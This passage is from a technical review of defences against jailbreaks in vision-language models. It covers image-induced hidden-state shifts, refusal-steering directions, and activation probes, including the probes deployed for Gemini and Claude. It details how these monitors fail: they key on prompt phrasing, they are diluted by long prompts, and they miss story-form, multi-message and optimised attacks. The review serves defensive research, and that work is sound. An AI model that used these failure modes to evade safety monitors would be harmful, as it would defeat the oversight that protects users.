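Yin and colleagues call the text refusal direction "CMRM-like" and the attack-specific one "ShiftDC-like", which is misleading. The vector that Liu and colleagues use in CMRM comes from comparing a request with and without a meaningless image, so it is much closer to the shared image direction. ShiftDC, from Zou and colleagues, removes the part of the shift that lies along a direction between harmful and harmless text, and that direction is closer to the text refusal direction. The comparison is informative about directions, but it does not test the two published defences.

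### The direction and size of the shift

In all 15 combinations, every prompt's shift had a positive cosine similarity with the average shift. The average shifts for benign and jailbreak images also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.949 (an angle of about 18 degrees) in LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16 and at least 0.75 (at most about 41 degrees) everywhere else. Adding an image seems to move the state in roughly the same direction whatever the image shows.

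Yin and colleagues conclude that benign and jailbreak images differ in how far they push the state along this direction. Their measurements support only a weak version of this. A hidden state's position along the shared direction distinguished the two kinds of image with an average AUROC of 0.66. It ranged from 0.44, slightly worse than chance, in Qwen2.5-VL at layer 7 to 0.99 in Pixtral at layer 10. (The position also depends on the request, so the size of the shift alone might do somewhat better.)

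A linear probe on the full hidden state reached 0.988, and removing the shared direction first made almost no difference, so most of the information that separates the images must lie in other directions. The researchers reject this conclusion because the length of the part perpendicular to the shared direction had an average AUROC of only 0.59, but vectors of the same length can point in different directions. Suppose the shared direction is (1, 0), benign images shift the state by (3, 2) and jailbreak images shift it by (3, −2). Both shifts are 3 units along the shared direction and 2 units perpendicular to it, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

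The near-perfect probe may simply be picking up the drawn words in many of the jailbreak images.

### Removing the shared direction

To test whether the shift affects refusal, Yin and colleagues computed the directions on half of the prompts and intervened on the other half. With a jailbreak image, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 10 of 63 test prompts (15.9%). Removing the shared direction at layer 16 raised this to 39 (61.9%). Using a random direction of the same size left the rate at 15.9%, so the size of the change alone does not explain the increase.

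The researchers kept only prompts that the model refuses as text, so it refused all 63 without an image. Adding an image to these prompts could therefore only reduce refusals. Zhang and colleagues included requests that models answer as text, and found that adding a blank image made many models refuse more often.

The gain was significantly larger than that of the random control in 13 of the 15 combinations. Eleven remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The other four were all at the earliest layer tested in their model. In every model the gain grew with depth, from 6–29 percentage points at the early layer to 54–79 at the late one. One likely reason is that the layers after an early intervention can still use information from the image and restore its effect.

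The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. A second run on LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16 gave 34.9% refusals, compared with 61.9% in the first, while the random control stayed at 15.9%. Yin and colleagues explain that the second run also tested prompts used to compute the direction, but this should have raised the figure. Across all combinations, the average gain was 41 points in the first run and 22 in the second.

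A third run, with 40 prompts, varied the strength of the intervention. The refusal rate was 32.5% at the normal strength, 57.5% at 1.5 times that strength, and 72.5% at double. The researchers describe a plateau just above the normal strength, but the rate kept rising up to double strength. They also give no random-direction control for the higher strengths, where it matters most. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a study of text-only models, random directions had no effect at moderate strength, but one of three disrupted refusals at very high strength.

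### What a random direction can rule out

A random direction is a fairly easy control to beat. Hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all of them, so it may have little effect on the model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes the difference between two real hidden states as a better baseline.

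In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much the choice of control matters. They added a vector meant to reduce flattery to the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, a text-only model. They scaled each control vector to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, rather than giving all control vectors the same length. The vector meant to reduce flattery had an effect of 4.23 on their scale. For each kind of control, the table gives the effect that only the strongest 5% exceeded.

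| Control | Effect exceeded by the strongest 5% |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 |
| Random directions within the first eight principal components | 3.84 |
| Directions from the same examples with randomly swapped labels | 4.12 |

The intended vector beat random directions by a wide margin but swapped-label directions only narrowly. The swapped-label control may be too strict, because a quarter of its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the intended vector. Stricter controls don't always change the result. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which also used text-only models, random directions, shuffled labels and matched disruption all had effects near zero.

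The VLM comparison lacks this stricter control, but the text refusal and attack-specific directions serve as partial controls. They raised refusals by an average of 17 and 26 points, respectively, compared with 22 for the shared direction in the same run. The shared direction is therefore better than a random one, but other directions also work.

### No intervention is best everywhere

The table shows the gain in refusals, in percentage points, averaged over the layers tested in each group of models. All figures come from the second run.

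| Models | Shared image direction | Text refusal direction | Attack-specific direction | "Ignore the image" | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) | 17 | 10 | 29 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 10 | 9 | 32 | −3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13 | 19 | 44 | 27 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 47 | 36 | 18 | 57 | −3 |

The attack-specific direction works best on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, while the instruction direction works best on Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. A developer who tested only LLaVA-1.5 would therefore choose the attack-specific direction, which does worse than the instruction direction on Pixtral.

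The instruction probably does not work by making the model ignore the image. On a set of questions about pictures, Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.5% both with and without such an instruction, but only 26.5% when it had no image. A plain request to ignore the image barely changed Pixtral's refusals, while the version in the table, styled as a critical system message, raised them by 57 points, so the forceful tone may simply make the model more cautious.

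Yin and colleagues also compared the interventions on both refusals and MMBench accuracy. They counted how often each intervention was on the Pareto front, meaning that no other did better on both measures. The instruction was on it in 9 combinations, the shared and attack-specific directions in 7 each, and the text refusal direction in 2. The random direction was also on it in 2, although it does not improve refusal. Many of the accuracy differences are within the noise of a 98-question test, so these counts are a poor guide to which intervention to use.

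The accuracy figures also probably contain an error. The shared direction and the text refusal direction have identical accuracy in all 15 combinations, on this test and on a second one with 190 questions, even though the two vectors differ considerably. The researchers recommend the shared direction partly because it is the only one whose accuracy loss stays within the noise in every family. If the published figures were right, the text refusal direction's loss would also stay within the noise.

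### Copying a direction to another model

LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both have hidden states with 5,120 entries, so a direction computed in one can be subtracted in the other. Yin and colleagues did this in both models with the shared image direction. Pixtral refused 70 to 90% of 20 jailbreak prompts with its own direction subtracted, depending on the layer, but at most 15% with LLaVA's. It refused 15 to 30% without any intervention. Subtracting Pixtral's direction left LLaVA's refusal rate at 40% at all three layers. The two models' directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities between 0.007 and 0.038.

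Within a single model, directions are much more stable. Wei and colleagues computed jailbreak directions in LLaVA-1.5-7B from three collections and three types of image, and every pair of the nine directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

The failed transfer does not show that the two models represent images differently, because the numbering of a hidden state's coordinates is arbitrary. Suppose one model stores "an image is present" in its first coordinate and another stores it in its second. The directions are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0, although both models encode the same information. A map that swaps the coordinates would turn one direction into the other.

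Researchers can estimate such a map from inputs that both models process. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), vectors that steer one text-only model usually worked about as well in another after a linear map. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that change the language of the answer transferred well between two Gemma models for some languages but poorly for others. NEARSIDE's direction for adversarial images also needed a map to work in a second VLM.

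Nobody has tried a map with the shared image direction. It would hardly be worth doing for a defence, because computing the direction from scratch takes only 50 to 97 prompts with benign images and a few minutes on one graphics processor.

### Overlap with the text refusal direction

The text refusal direction had a positive cosine similarity with the shared image direction in all 15 combinations, averaging 0.35 and ranging from 0.17 to 0.65. (The text refusal direction must point from refusal towards compliance, since subtracting it raises refusals.) This similarity is far above chance, but at 0.35 only about 12% of the shared direction's squared length lies along the text refusal direction, so most of an image's effect on the hidden state is unrelated to it.

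Yin and colleagues calculate the probability of getting 15 positive signs by chance as 0.5¹⁵, or about 0.00003. This calculation treats the 15 combinations as independent, but three layers of one model are closely related. With five independent models, the probability would be 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

The choice of prompts may also contribute to the overlap. The model refused all of them as text, so if the benign images led it to answer some, the average shift would include a move from refusal to compliance. The researchers similarly suggest that the directions overlap because both end in compliance. The overlap is therefore weak evidence about whether images change the model's judgement of harm.

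### Two ways to count refusals

Yin and colleagues measured all the refusal rates so far by checking the very start of each answer for phrases from a list of refusals. When they had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, judge the answers again, the two methods agreed on only 43% of the labels.

With a jailbreak image and no intervention, the judge classified 81 to 95% of answers as refusals, compared with 11 to 32% for the word list. Removing the shared direction raised the refusal rate by an average of 8 points as measured by the judge and 41 points as measured by the word list. By the judge's measure, removing it still raised the rate more than the random control did in 13 of the 15 combinations, so the conclusion that the direction matters holds with either method.

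The intervention's usefulness depends on whether the judge or the list is right. If the judge is right, most of the jailbreak images failed even without the intervention. An improvement of 8 points could still be substantial, because a rise from 88% to 96% would remove two thirds of the remaining failures. Yin and colleagues say that the judge recognises soft refusals and deflections that the list misses. That is plausible, but the judge may also count confused or evasive answers that a person would not call refusals, and there are no human labels to check against.

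In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), the judge Llama Guard 3 usually found fewer refusals than a word list in fine-tuned Gemma models. It found more in the base model (3.2% against 0.4%), which does not reliably use the standard refusal phrases.

### Total shift and projected shift

Yin and colleagues found near-identical total shifts for benign and jailbreak images, whereas Wei and colleagues found that benign inputs barely move along the jailbreak direction, which points from refused towards jailbroken inputs. These findings need not conflict, because Wei and colleagues measured only the part of the shift that lies along that direction.

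An example in two dimensions shows that both results can hold at once. Let the jailbreak direction be (0, 1), and suppose a benign image shifts the state by (10, 0.5) and a jailbreak image by (10, 4). The cosine similarity of the two shifts is

(10 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) / (10.01 × 10.77) = 0.95,

about the same as in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The normalised shift along the jailbreak direction is 0.5 / 10.01 = 0.05 for the benign image and 4 / 10.77 = 0.37 for the jailbreak image. These values are typical of the ones that Wei and colleagues report for benign inputs and jailbreaks. A large movement common to all images dominates the total shift and hides a small difference that matters for refusal.

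The studies also use different benign inputs, harmless questions in one and harmful requests with a benign image in the other. The success of removing the benign-image shift suggests that a benign image affects refusal when the request is harmful. Testing whether it causes a smaller shift for harmless questions would require pairing harmful and harmless requests with the same benign and jailbreak images, and measuring the total and projected shifts in all four cases.

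## Why detectors fail on new data, and what deployed systems use

A detector can separate attacks from benign inputs in one test and do much worse in another, as HiddenDetect did when other groups re-tested it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in text-only models. They trained classifiers on hidden states, the same approach many of the detectors in earlier sections use, then changed the test prompts to find out what the classifiers responded to.

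### Text probes on unfamiliar data

The study used seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifier for each model was a support vector machine, a standard method for separating data into two groups, trained on last-token states from the top layer. The benign prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

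The table gives the percentage of prompts classified correctly for three of the models. The familiar data are held-out prompts from the training collections. Dolly contains only benign prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
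| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Every probe was over 98% accurate on familiar data. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new data, but their full results show drops of 4 to 21 points on Dolly and 56 to 99 points on the collections of harmful requests. The probes therefore fail mainly by missing harmful requests.

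A badly placed threshold could explain only some of this. The Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts, so the flagged Dolly prompts scored higher than every HarmBench prompt.

### Phrasing and trigger words

For comparison, the researchers trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. Their accuracy on familiar data was 84 to 100%, and usually over 95%. A classifier can therefore be accurate on such data without understanding harm, as Hua and colleagues' test with FLAVA also suggested. This doesn't yet show that the probes also rely on wording.

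To test this directly, the next experiment used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts to remove their typical phrasing. On AdvBench with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 96.0%, and it reached at least 82.7% in every reported case. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. They also reacted to single words, flagging 40 to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process".

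The cleaning step is flawed because its instructions asked for replacements that sound or look like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some cleaned prompts may therefore be odd English, and paraphrasing would have removed that oddness along with the phrasing. It would also help to paraphrase the original harmful prompts and check whether the probes then miss them.

Reading a different layer did not solve the problem. Probes on the first layer, where the model has hardly processed the prompt, were 94 to 98% accurate on familiar data. On AdvBench, probes on the first, middle and last layers were all between 23 and 46% accurate. Base models without safety training gave similar results.

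When the researchers asked three of the models themselves whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every collection. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the probing method. It may lie more in the training data, because nothing in these collections makes phrasing a less useful cue for a probe. Matched pairs like those of Zheng and colleagues would do this, but the study does not test whether probes trained on such pairs would also fail.

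### Probes on image inputs

There seems to be no equally direct test for VLMs. Such a test would keep a picture's layout, typeface and accompanying question the same and change only the harmful part, for example by replacing the drawn word "bomb" with "bread". Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues edited images in a similar way, but to study the model's verdicts, not to test a detector.

The closest design is the one Li and colleagues used to look for safety neurons in VLMs. They paired every image with the same neutral question, so the text could not reveal which images were harmful, and they tested on images from other sources. However, their safe training images came from general photo collections and their harmful ones from safety datasets, so a classifier could still separate the two by picture style.

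Probes on image inputs have more shortcuts available than text probes, including drawn words and the look of generated pictures. Other kinds of detector already show similar failures. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports that ProCap, a trained classifier for images with text, scored 80.8% on its own benchmark but 47.3% and 49.8% on two others. (The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.)

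False alarms are also common when harmless inputs resemble attacks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that VLM jailbreak detectors flagged more than 10%, and up to 44.5%, of harmless image-text inputs that look harmful. In tests by Jing and colleagues, JailDAM flagged 34% of harmless role-play prompts and HiddenDetect flagged 9 to 12%.

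### Asking the model to classify the prompt

If a model recognises harm when asked about it, a probe might work better just after the question. Tillman and Mossing tried this idea on GPT-4o in 2025, and David and Fomin (2026) tested it in *Prompted to Discriminate*. After the user's message, David and Fomin instruct the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of this instruction, before the model responds. The system then discards the instruction and lets the model answer the user as usual. The instruction is 29 tokens long, so it adds little computation.

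David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, used 13 collections of text prompts. They left out one collection at a time, trained a linear probe on the others, and tested it on the one left out. Nine collections contain malicious prompts, which they compared with a shared pool of benign ones. The table gives averages over these nine. In the "A/B" version, the instruction offers the labels A and B instead of "malicious" and "benign".

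| Model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, A/B | AUROC, malicious/benign | Caught at 1% false positives, no instruction | Caught, A/B | Caught, malicious/benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 30.9% | 22.5% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 17.8% | 35.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 30.2% | 34.4% | 34.7% |

Even without the instruction, the probes ranked prompts from collections not used in training fairly well. These results look much better than those in *False Sense of Security*, partly because AUROC does not depend on the threshold and probably also because these probes were trained on many more collections.

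The instruction raised the AUROC by up to 4 points. Meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones by this measure, so the gain comes mainly from asking the model to classify at all. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, using the real labels helped a lot on Llama. The probes still missed about half or more of the malicious prompts, and detection fell sharply in some cases that the averages don't show. On Qwen, the instruction reduced detection of one collection of prompt injections from 14.9% to 0.5%.

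The improvement in Gemma can be partly explained. A difference-in-means direction computed from all but one source of attacks detected attacks from the remaining source with an AUROC of 0.74. Adding text after the prompt raised this to about 0.93, because the directions for different sources became much more alike. Any added text had this effect, even an unrelated sentence about the ocean. In Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without added text.

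David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harm itself, and they tested only chat-style text. Running the probe on prompts like "How to make a bread" would show whether the instruction makes a probe less dependent on phrasing.

### The choice of benign prompts

The benign prompts in a test can matter as much as the attacks. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured how certain a text-only model is about the next word as it reads a prompt. They applied the logit lens to every token at a middle layer and computed the entropy of the resulting word probabilities,

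H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all vocabulary items v,

which is higher when the model is less certain. Their best score on two of the three models was the share of steps at which the entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B that direction is down, and in Gemma-7B it is up. If the entropy in Llama goes 5.0, 4.2, 4.5, 3.1, 2.0, it falls at three of four steps, so the score is 0.75.

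The researchers compared three collections of harmful requests with two sets of ordinary benign prompts, and then with benign prompts from JailbreakBench, which closely resemble harmful ones. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Model | Ordinary benign prompts | Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

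With the second benign set, all three averages are below chance. For one harmful collection on Llama, the AUROC was 0.09. The score still separates the harmful prompts from the benign ones very well, but in the wrong direction, so it must be measuring something other than harm, such as the structure of the prompt.

Nikolenko and colleagues accept this and say the score depends on the chosen benign set. They add that most real requests are routine, so the result need not mean many false alarms in normal use. That argument is reasonable for an average user, but less so for someone who regularly asks about security or drugs for legitimate reasons.

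Plots of hidden states also change with the benign set, as Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TERM*. They plotted seven families of jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B against four benign sets, using the first three principal components. The families lay in different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including those in XSTest. The researchers caution that the plots cannot show whether the families share a safety direction in the full hidden-state space.

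They took the variation as a reason to build a defence without any fixed direction. TERM monitors how widely the model spreads its attention while it writes an answer, and compares this with the spread while it read the prompt. A lasting increase raises a control value C between 0 and 1. TERM then rescales the change that one layer makes to the hidden states of recent tokens:

new output = input + ω (output − input), with ω = 1 − βC, limited to between −1 and 1,

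where β sets the strength. If the layer would move a state from (1, 1) to (3, 2) and ω is 0.5, the new output is (2, 1.5). A negative ω reverses the change.

Dang and colleagues report that, on three text-only models, TERM blocked more jailbreaks on average and refused fewer harmless requests than seven other defences. This shows that a defence can work without relying on a shared direction. Such a direction may still exist, since Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors often worked across jailbreak types.

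### Probes in use at Google and Anthropic

At least two large developers have published work on probes for their own products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks. The paper's tests use prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The biggest problem they found was prompt length. A probe that averages its score over all tokens can miss a short harmful request in a long document. Suppose 10 consecutive tokens score 8 and the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.91, which looks harmless. The researchers instead selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest one, which is 8 here.

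The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge. All figures are error rates in per cent.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-message attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 |
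| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 |

The selected probe was trained only on short prompts, and changing how it combines token scores fixed most of the length problem. Attacks spread over several messages remained difficult to detect. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for the judge. When the probe passed only uncertain cases (fewer than 10% of prompts) to the judge, the overall error was lower than for either alone, though the error bars are wide.

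Anthropic's system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, also has two stages. It looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is answering. If its score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

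final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

An alarm from the probe only triggers this check, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe. In December 2025, the developers ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Most detectors in the earlier sections would raise far too many false alarms at this scale, and the second stage is much of the reason this system does not.

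People trying to break the system found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report that this is the lowest rate of any system they tested, but one event is too few for a firm comparison. At the previous version's rate of 0.00878 per thousand attempts, the expected number of vulnerabilities would be 1.7, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%.

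The main improvement over that version is a roughly eightfold reduction in compute. The probe also improves accuracy, because it and the external classifier make the same errors less often than two external classifiers do.

### Systems with published tests only

Some newer systems run in ordinary serving software, but their published results come from tests rather than user traffic. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for a model from Reflection AI. The probe processes every token of an agent's work and retains information from earlier ones. Its training labels cover short passages rather than whole conversations, so it can learn to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows. With both set to flag at most 5% of benign validation examples, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and a language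 model that read the text detected 72.7%.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, used probes to block answers from Qwen3-4B. Attack success on HarmBench fell from 39.4% to 3.3%, while refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.1%.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how a particular version of a model represents its inputs, so developers have to recheck it after an update. Attackers who know which detector a system uses can also optimise their inputs against it, and Kramár and colleagues report that their own techniques do little to prevent this.

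Gemini and Claude both accept images, but the published tests of their probes use text, so they do not show whether the probes would catch a request drawn in a picture or an optimised image perturbation. A threshold chosen on text could also lead a probe to flag many harmless pictures, much as D'Incà and colleagues' text direction did before re-centring.
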